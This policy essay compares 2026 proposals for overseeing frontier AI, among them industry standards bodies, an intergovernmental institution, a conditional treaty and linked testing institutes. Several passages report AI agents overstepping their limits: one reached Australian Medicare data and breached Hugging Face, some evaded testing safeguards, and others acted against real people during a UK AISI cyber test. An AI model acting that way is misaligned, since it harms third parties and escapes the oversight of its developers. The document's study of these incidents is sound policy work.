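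Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. This is the most ambitious and least developed part of the proposal. Refusing a model entry to the US market would delay its sale, but its developer could still train a successor and use it internally. Slowing development would require rules about what happens inside the companies, which Hassabis's 30-day review does not cover. Thomas, by contrast, wants examiners to look at training and at models used only internally.

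### From an American body to an international one

Hassabis hopes that a US body would give other countries a starting point for shared standards, and that they would then agree on how to manage the most serious risks. He briefed European officials before publishing the essay, according to Axios, but he names no treaty, founding members or timetable.

In the meantime, the market requirement could partly extend the American test to other countries. A French or Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to pass it, and its own government might then see little reason to write a different one. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many national regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. He also points out that a government that builds a model for its own military doesn't need access to the American market, so the requirement wouldn't affect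 it.

Influence of this kind would also leave other countries following rules they had no part in writing, which falls short of the consensus Hassabis wants. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. According to Thomas, Google's white paper sets out a longer-term system of mutual recognition, in which each country would test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. That would suit Britain, which already has testers, better than a country that would have to build an institute first.

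### Amodei's aviation regulator

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a stricter arrangement a month before Hassabis's essay. Amodei wants Congress and the administration to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aircraft must meet the FAA's safety standards before they can carry passengers. He argues that frontier models should likewise have to pass tests and audits, and that the government should block or withdraw any that fail. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates Amodei's essay to June 10, two days before the government restricted Anthropic's models, and quotes its call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

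Although one proposal is modelled on an aviation regulator and the other on a financial one, both would have outsiders test a model before release, and both leave room for private testers. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Under Amodei's proposal, however, a federal agency could block a model from the start, while under Hassabis's, developers could ignore the result until the government made the test compulsory.

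If the government makes tests binding immediately, unproven tests may keep useful models off the market. If it waits for proof that the tests work, developers can release dangerous models in the meantime, and those with the most to lose from a binding test may keep finding fault with it. Hassabis's plan is easier to start because a voluntary body needs no new power to block releases. But Thomas considers legislation essential for compulsory membership and binding rules, so the two men would eventually need Congress to pass much the same legislation.

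### The White House review and the September accord

The proposal gained support quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. According to Kahn, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of regulation, told people he preferred it to direct government regulation. None of these endorsements committed anyone to a particular design or settled the harder question of who may fail a model.

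Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC (Claims Journal, 2026). According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give the technology industry and Wall Street, which was worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, a larger part in setting safety standards. Bloomberg's sources could not say how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do. Thomas thinks the SEC is a poor choice of supervisor because it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats. He would instead build the supervising agency out of CAISI.

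The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. A fuller Chinese summary of the same report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. According to this account, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. The sources for all of this were unnamed, but *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also notes that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body.

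At the end of September, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary framework instead. The guests included Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as non-binding, with four tiers. Companies that build the most advanced models promise to keep several layers of internal controls, run regular stress tests and employ independent evaluators to audit new capabilities.

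The promise to use outside evaluators has some value, since companies have now made it publicly and in front of the president. But the accord is much weaker than the plan Bessent had helped develop, which would have created a regulator. Under the accord, a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment at most.

### The companies' own plan

By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a standards body of their own, though the public record on this is thin. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with the other two and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier, Amodei had called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. The talks had begun before that, according to unnamed sources in The Information's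 *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Almost everything else known about the plan comes from a second report nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies intended to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, budget or chief executive.

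In 李's summary, the Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn developers' existing promises into specific standards of practice, and set qualifications for auditors. Those qualifications would complement the White House accord, which commits companies to hiring evaluators but, as Leong describes it, creates no body to decide which evaluators are competent.

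Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the Authority to supplement its work. But nobody had settled whether the Authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. This is a large gap, because the case for industry funding is mainly that it would improve testing. If the Authority only wrote standards and approved auditors, it would leave testing to a poorly funded institute and whichever firms the developers hired.

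The working group had also discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nobody had yet approached some of these people, but the names suggest that the companies wanted credibility with both parties and with the small community of researchers who already test models.

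Competitors were suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. 李 reports similar worries that the Authority could be a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies helped found, doubted that such organisations solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them to respond to public concern.

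### The six questions, with and without a supervisor

The table puts the six questions from the start to Hassabis's July proposal and to the Authority as The Information's sources described it.

| Question | Hassabis's proposal | The reported Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it a mandate? | The US government, which would establish and oversee it | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by agreement |
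| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Presumably the founding companies; no known budget |
| Which models do testers see, and when? | Models above set benchmark scores, up to 30 days before release; voluntary at first | Models due for deployment, through outside testers; Meta and many open-source developers probably not in the first round |
| What does it publish? | Developers would publish model details; no stated policy for the body's own findings | Rules for reporting incidents; no known policy for test results |
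| What follows a failed test? | Nothing binding at first; later, no entry to the US market | No known penalty |
| Which countries does it cover? | The United States, including foreign models on sale there; others by later agreement | Three American companies; wider membership undecided |

An unsupervised Authority would keep the advantages that supporters emphasise most. It could pay a tester $1 million a year and replace an outdated test within weeks. It might adopt new rules faster than a supervised one, because Thomas's proposal would require the supervising agency to approve each rule. It would also be harder for a White House to steer.

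First, without a law, the Authority could not make anyone join. FINRA's rules bind brokers because the law requires brokers to belong and a government agency has approved the rules. American courts do not let a private organisation's rules take legal effect without that approval. The Authority could bind a company only by contract, and a company that disliked a rule could refuse to sign or leave. 李 reports that Meta's models might fall under the Authority's standards later if they became capable enough, but it is hard to see how the Authority could require this without a law.

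Its members would also have less reason to keep improving the rules. Thomas expects even a supervised body to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop, unless the supervisor can set a deadline and impose its own rule if the body misses it. The Authority's founders would face no such deadline. An incident like the Hugging Face breach might create public pressure to do more, but that pressure tends to fade, and a difficult new test would still cost them money.

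Whoever decides which models count as frontier determines which companies bear the cost of testing and, in most designs, which of them vote on the rules. Thomas gives this job to the supervisor because established developers would want to define the category to suit themselves. Hassabis gives it to his Standards Body, but under federal oversight. The Authority would set its own benchmarks, and a small developer that thought them unfair would have no agency to appeal to.

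The lack of a federal supervisor would weaken the coordinated slowdown most. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk antitrust lawsuits, and Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety. Even with legal protection, each company would need to believe that the others were slowing down. A federal supervisor could inspect them and punish a company that cheated. Without one, they would have to rely on each other's word or on auditors they had agreed to admit.

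Voluntary standards can still work, as UL's did for hair dryers, but manufacturers who ignored that standard risked action by the CPSC. No agency with a clear mandate would back the Authority in the same way, because CAISI cannot recall a model and the government improvised when it intervened in June.

Thomas suggests that the president could restore part of the supervision without waiting for Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust liability. The developers' body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. The plan would need the cooperation of the White House, which has already let one draft order stall.

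## The case for a new intergovernmental body

Both industry plans leave out most governments. During 2026, a growing number of governments asked instead for an intergovernmental body, whose member states would carry out its rules at home.

### Why national regulators may not be enough

Australian regulators could hardly have prevented OpenAI's agent from reaching their country's Medicare statistics. A government can set conditions on the sale of a model, as the EU does and as Hassabis wants the United States to do, but OpenAI was using its agents for its own work in another country, not selling them to Australia. Only the US government could have inspected that work beforehand, and it had no system for doing so. To protect Australians from the next such agent, their prime minister needs a commitment from the US government about what American developers do inside their companies.

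Governments increasingly describe the risks of frontier AI as global. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls them "inherently global" and says that no single state, company or international organisation can manage them all. But harm that crosses borders doesn't by itself justify a new body, since strict American regulation would protect Australians too, even without a treaty.

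The case depends on competition between states. A government that slows its own developers may lose business and military advantage to a rival that does not. Each may then prefer weak rules, even if both would be safer with strong ones. An agreement lets each government be strict on condition that the other is, provided each can check that the other complies. This is probably the best argument for international rules, though it mainly supports a deal among the few countries where frontier developers work and gives no reason to include other countries.

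Supporters also argue that only governments can make a developer do something it has refused to do. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight duties with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. An international body would usually act through its member states, which would be obliged to pass laws and punish companies that broke them. It would mainly help by making those laws similar enough that a developer would gain little by moving.

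Barbados's argument is about who gets a say. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, told a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that will apply to them. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never taken part in a discussion of the subject before. Mottley also wants a "kill switch", which would give the buyer's government the right to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and thinks a developer should pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank.

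This is partly a matter of fairness, but a country that cannot test models or respond to attacks is also easier to harm. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). There are more high-income countries, but the difference is far too small to explain that gap. Poorer countries may also face problems that testers in London or Washington would miss. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer might never notice these failures if it tests its safeguards mostly in English.

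The argument from competition supports a small body that includes the United States and China, while the argument from representation supports one that includes nearly every country. A single body could try to serve both purposes, but its designers would have to decide whether countries without a frontier developer get an equal vote on rules for those that have one.

### The September call

Norway and Finland drafted the most prominent request for such a body, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It is dated September 21 and carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published the call a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The text, about a page long, mentions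 AI systems that have recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation, then makes one request each of companies, governments and UN members.

The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd because a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself. If the leaders meant that governments should require the tests, they left that out of their request to governments.

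That request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Existing institutes could do much of this without a new organisation.

Finally, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which extra duties begin.

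Stanciuc paraphrases the verification task as verifying compliance, which would be a much bigger job than enabling verification. To verify compliance, an institution needs inspectors and a right of entry, either to companies or to the national authorities that supervise them. It could enable verification by publishing test methods or training national inspectors, without ever seeing a model. The signatories' looser wording would fit either kind of institution. They may have chosen it because they disagreed, or because they wanted to leave the question to later negotiators.

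The thresholds are equally open. Suppose governments had agreed to treat the ability to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without human help as a threshold, and a model reached it. Under the call, the institution would then bring states together, but the leaders do not say who would measure the ability, how quickly states would have to meet, or whether they could order the developer to do anything. A meeting would still have some value, because after the incidents of May and June, governments learned what had happened separately and months late, and had no agreed place to discuss it.

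The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. None of the first signatories is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the leading Chinese developers, so the governments with the most direct authority over frontier models had not joined. Of the ten founding members of the network of testing institutes, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were represented among the first signatories.

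Governments that did not sign were not always opposed to international rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline, but France hosted its own summit in November, where 17 states and 10 developers endorsed a separate call. The Norwegian and Finnish text stayed open for signature, and by November 20 it had the support of 32 states and the Commission. Support grew quickly over those two months, though signing commits a government to very little.

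### What the United Nations has done

On September 23, the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists four speakers: Yoshua Bengio, vice-chair of the UN's scientific panel; Altman of OpenAI; Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agent had breached. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings at the meeting that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

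Bengio made the strongest proposal. He called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get permission before going ahead, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The September call contains nothing as strong. The Security Council can in principle bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

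At the Bridgetown summit on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation of advanced models; and help for countries that could not otherwise implement these measures. He also wanted countries to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses.

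Three days before the summit, Gill had described the proposal more modestly, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" and that countries could use it to build their own national safety arrangements. That sounds like the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST, CAISI's parent institution, published in 2023 for organisations to adapt to their own needs. A guide would help a government that has no testers and doesn't know where to begin, but it is harder to see how it would provide independent oversight of a developer that did not want any. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, all of which governments regulate with binding law.

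The timetable is uncertain. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for a new body. The agenda for the Bridgetown meeting did not include a negotiated outcome, and its call to action focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

The UN already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. They assess existing research and write an annual report, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects. The General Assembly required the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do. The panel also cannot demand a model from a developer or inspect a laboratory.

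The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for the Dialogue's first session, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Participants can compare national policies and look for common ground, but they cannot adopt binding rules. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

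Guterres describes the panel as giving all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue as giving each of them a voice. Neither has the authority to carry out the three tasks in the September call. The panel could advise on where to set a threshold, for example, but someone else would have to check whether a model had crossed it. Governments would have to make a new decision to grant such powers, whether to a UN body or to a new organisation outside the UN.

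### Certifying countries instead of companies

Researchers have described such an organisation in more detail than diplomats have. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's own system of AI regulation meets an international standard. It would not examine models or developers.

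Member states would first agree on minimum standards for national oversight. Each country would then write them into law and supervise its developers, perhaps through licences. The organisation would check whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them, and would grant or refuse a certificate to the country as a whole. International bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering already supervise states in a similar way.

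Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting the inputs needed to build AI, such as specialised chips, to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so that each country that joined would add to the pressure on those that had not.

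If the organisation withdrew a country's certificate because the regulator never inspected the country's one successful developer, that developer would lose its customers in every member state. It would then have a reason to ask its own government for stricter supervision, whereas companies usually lobby for less. Other exporters that used the developer's model to design or make their products would ask for the same thing.

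This design avoids some of the hardest diplomatic problems. The organisation could be fairly small, since it would inspect a few dozen regulators, and it would not need to hold copies of any company's models. Governments would keep their own laws and secrets. The design would also cover the Medicare incident better than a test at the point of sale, because a country's standards could apply to models that a developer uses only internally. Australia could complain that the United States was failing to supervise OpenAI, and the organisation could investigate.

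But the import ban is hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes. Members would need paperwork on the use of AI throughout the supply chain, and exporters would have good reason to leave things out. The ban is even harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download one without importing any goods.

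The ban would also harm members most if they used it against the United States, the country that mattered most. They would lose little by refusing AI products from a small economy, but refusing American ones would mean giving up many of the best models and much of the software built on them. Members might well overlook an American failure, and other countries would notice.

A country-wide certificate also doesn't guarantee that every model developed there is safe. A good regulator can still miss a dangerous model, and a review of the country's whole legal system would probably come too late to catch it. The proposal by Trager and colleagues also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep a military project outside the system.

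### A treaty with conditions

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes a body with somewhat more direct duties. Scientists from China and Western countries issued it through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among AI researchers. The body would bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires, which are signs of danger that trigger a response. It could later set standards for verifying what states do at home. Like Trager and colleagues, the scientists mention market access as a possible reward for compliance.

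In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals published since 2023 and recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" centred on the response to a tripwire. States would agree in advance that development above a certain threshold needs strict oversight and must pause if the risk turns out to be unacceptable, but they would not otherwise promise to stop developing AI.

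The threshold is an amount of computation. For a standard language model, the number of arithmetic operations used in training is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of words) it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

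or more than three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A developer chooses both numbers before it starts training, so it can notify the authorities before anybody knows what the model will be able to do.

Under the treaty, crossing the threshold would trigger audits of the model, the developer's protection against theft, and its governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development, whereas today's institutes can only advise developers. The plan therefore falls between creating a new intergovernmental body and strengthening the network of existing institutes.

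The treaty would reach models earlier than Hassabis's review, which starts at most 30 days before release. It would also cover models that a developer never intended to sell. A government might find a conditional promise easier to accept than an immediate halt. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign because it expects that nobody will ever find an unacceptable risk.

The plan's biggest gap is that it doesn't define "unacceptable". Suppose UK AISI concludes that a new American model might escape its developer's control, and CAISI disagrees. The treaty would need a rule for deciding between them, and a vote would not be purely scientific. UK AISI answers to a minister, and CAISI has moved closer to the White House. Their governments would face heavy pressure to protect a national company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or to delay a foreign one. Negotiators would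 also have to decide what evidence would end a pause.

Computation also becomes a less reliable threshold over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the model in the example would need only 4 × 10^24 operations after two years, well below the EU's threshold. The treaty would have to lower its threshold regularly, which would bring in more companies, including many whose models are harmless. Enforcing the treaty would also require detecting secret training runs in countries that had promised not to hold them.

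### The six questions

| Question | The September call | International AI Organization | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it a mandate? | UN members, if they decide to create it | States that join | States that ratify the treaty |
| Who pays? | Not stated | Presumably its members | Presumably governments, through their own institutes |
| Which models do testers see, and when? | Frontier models before deployment; the institution's own access is not stated | None directly; national regulators supervise developers | Models above a computation threshold, during development |
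| What does it publish? | Governments would share reports of serious incidents | At least the list of certified countries, since importers need it | Not settled |
| What follows a failed test? | Possibly a meeting of states | The country may lose its certificate, and then its export markets | A pause in development |
| Which countries does it cover? | Open to all; 32 states and the Commission by November 20 | Its members, with trade pressure on everyone else | Its parties; much weaker without both the United States and China |

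Money gets surprisingly little attention in these plans, even though the argument for an industry body starts with the cost of hiring engineers. The International AI Organization would need lawyers and auditors more than people to test frontier models, so it might manage on ordinary public salaries. The institutes under a conditional treaty could not, because they would have to produce findings strong enough to justify stopping a company's most valuable project and defend those findings against the company's own experts.

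### If Washington and Beijing stay out

The usual objection is that a binding global agreement is unachievable. Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, while developers release new models every few months. The United States, which has the most important developers, has rejected international controls. A treaty without it would bind governments with few or no frontier models to restrain, and might give them a false sense of security.

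Supporters can reply that the first members need not be the most powerful states. A coalition of willing states could write common rules, test them on one another, and admit others later. The 32 signatories of the September call could be the starting group. Pairs of countries are also making their own arrangements. On November 12 Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway helped start the September call, and Britain was not among its first signatories, so the two calls may be less separate than they appear from the lists.

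A coalition could exert the most pressure by restricting access to its markets. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the Bridgetown summit that access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris call. But eight of the first 20 signatories belong to the EU, which sets trade policy for all its members, so Germany or Spain could not ban an import from an uncertified country on its own. The Commission president's signature helps, but new EU trade rules would also need the support of governments that had not signed.

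It is also unclear whether the coalition would win a confrontation. The US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June, so it will not be very worried if foreigners threaten to refuse American models. The threat would worry the developers more, since they want the revenue, and they might press Washington to cooperate. They would press harder if the market at stake were larger, so a coalition that included the whole EU would have far more influence than 32 scattered states.

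Members could take some useful steps without confrontation. They could agree to warn one another within days when an AI agent enters a system without permission, rather than wait months for the developer to do so. They could pay for shared testers, so that Kenya or Moldova would not have to build an institute from nothing. They could also put the same terms in every government contract for AI: evidence of outside testing, prompt notice of incidents, and the right to switch the model off, which Mottley called "a condition of the sale". A developer might be more willing to accept those terms from 32 governments than to negotiate with Barbados alone. The terms would not cover models that a developer kept for its own use, such as the agents that reached Australia's Medicare data, unless the governments also made the developer's internal conduct a condition of the contract.

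## The case for strengthening and linking the existing institutes

Supporters of this approach want governments to give the existing testing institutes firmer legal powers, more money and closer links instead of building a new body. The institutes could also share testers and warn one another about rogue agents.

Strengthening and linking the existing institutes would take less time than creating an international body. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA did not open until 1957. AI developers now release several generations of models in that time. UK AISI tested an unreleased Anthropic model within a year of its founding, because one government could create the institute without a treaty or a new law.

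A new body would also have to hire from the same small group of people as the existing institutes. The companies planning the Standards Authority have already considered people from METR and CAISI as advisers. Recruiting full-time staff from those organizations would weaken them before the Authority could run its own tests.

Government secrets are even harder to replace than staff. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would help an attacker, a tester may need classified information. The United States and China would each be unlikely to share such material with a body that included the other. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate. In a commentary with the same title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security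 and Technology, a think tank, accepts that these are real assets but points out that the US government still lacks usable arrangements for getting them to CAISI's testers.

Experience matters too, and UK AISI has gained some from its own failure. In August it reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they went beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, it was ready to resume most of the work by October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident reflects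 badly on the institute, but a new body would face the same danger with less experience and no national cyber agency to call on.

### OpenAI moves between an agency and a network

OpenAI has supported both a new international body and a network of existing institutes, sometimes within the same month. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* describes an early letter in which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an agency like the IAEA.

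On May 13, 2026, hours before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, returned to the idea. He said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The body would resemble the IAEA, but governments would build it by linking CAISI with other countries' institutes. The IAEA has a treaty and its own inspectors, whom member states agree to admit, whereas a network of institutes has only the staff and access that each government is willing to lend it.

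OpenAI's June 2 blueprint concentrated on CAISI. Congress would establish the centre in law, fund it and let it hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay. National security agencies would lend it people and data. Once it had enough capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

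The blueprint also covers models that never reach the public. Private organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above a capability threshold. They would look at powerful models in internal use and at progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Unlike pre-release reviews, these assessments could cover systems like the agents that reached Australia's Medicare statistics.

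Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the blueprint reasonable. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Ball argues that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, would keep the process from becoming a licensing system. Khan worries more that Congress would override state laws on the same risks, as the blueprint proposes, before CAISI had working tests. State rules, including the California law already in force, would then disappear with nothing ready to replace them.

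Under OpenAI's proposal, the international network of institutes would begin by developing shared methods. It could later help governments assess whether others were carrying out agreed safeguards. This resembles the "verification" in the September call by Norway, Finland and their co-signatories, but OpenAI would leave it to existing institutes.

Six days after the blueprint, OpenAI again described a new organisation. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) says that an international body should ultimately help coordinate the leading AI efforts, and that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the suggestion did not come only from its lobbyists. Slowing development would take far more authority than the blueprint gives CAISI, which could not delay even one release.

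Altman proposed a different plan in the Financial Times on July 1. A US-led international forum of governments, independent experts and others would set standards, analyse models' abilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman also wanted the forum to govern the developers and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

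Access to the technology is a real incentive for a country without a frontier developer. Kenya, for example, might accept common safety rules in return for reliable access to the best American models. The incentive is much weaker for China, which has strong models of its own, and weaker still for OpenAI, which already owns the technology. To govern the developers, the forum would therefore need another source of power, such as national laws. The US government had cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models only weeks earlier, so other governments would also want to know whether a US-led forum could do the same to them.

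### The September paper and the November thresholds

In September, OpenAI began to separate national rules from international ones. On September 9, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory safety regulation in the United States, voluntary standards that developers could start on immediately, and compatible standards abroad. The shared standards would include rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues for starting at home because the United States needs a strong national system before it can lead on international standards.

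OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on September 21 and came closest to a plan for linking the institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists institutes in ten countries that OpenAI would build on: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes would work on standards through CAISI and national industry bodies.

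The standards would cover how to measure progress towards RSI, including how much research a company's AI systems do on their own. They would also cover human oversight, such as which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person, and how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity. An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover failures during testing as well as those in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). With such a standard, Australia and the United States could at least have agreed on how serious the Medicare breach was and how quickly OpenAI should report it.

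OpenAI said these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. This is compatible with Lehane's call for mandatory American rules, but the international part of the plan would not be binding by itself.

OpenAI compared its plan with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. The two examples support different designs. The International Civil Aviation Organization is a UN agency created by treaty, and would be a precedent for a new body. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators through a small secretariat and a charter that creates no legal obligations, is much closer to what OpenAI described.

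Within days, news broke that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. A network that runs through CAISI would be exposed to such decisions unless the US government promised not to make them.

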